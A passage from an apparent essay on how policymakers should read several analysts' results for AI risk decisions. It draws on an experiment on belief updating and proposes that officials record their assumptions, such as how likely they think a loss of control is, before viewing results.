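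A minister who sees three recommendations could also pick the one they already wanted. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some evidence on this. Participants stated their beliefs about a question before and after seeing either one extreme result or several results that included it. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result and ended up closer to the middle of the range. Seeing nine results had no clear advantage over seeing three, and participants found several results harder to think about than one. When they described how they had made sense of several results, four said they had looked for the one correct analysis, and only one said they had chosen the analysis that best matched their beliefs.

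The participants were mostly recruited through a university and had no stake in the answer, so a minister with a manifesto to defend might behave worse than they did. But such a minister can already hire a team that is likely to give the preferred answer, and people who read only that team's report would not learn that other teams disagree.

Balaji and colleagues suggest a further safeguard. Their tool shows reviewers which choices analysts disagreed about and how much each choice affected the results, but not the direction in which each option moves them, so reviewers have to judge the options on their merits. Before opening the reporting table, an official could likewise write down their definition of catastrophe, how likely they think a loss of control is, and whether they expect AI progress to slow. They could then look up what teams with the same assumptions recommended, and would have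 to explain any different choice.
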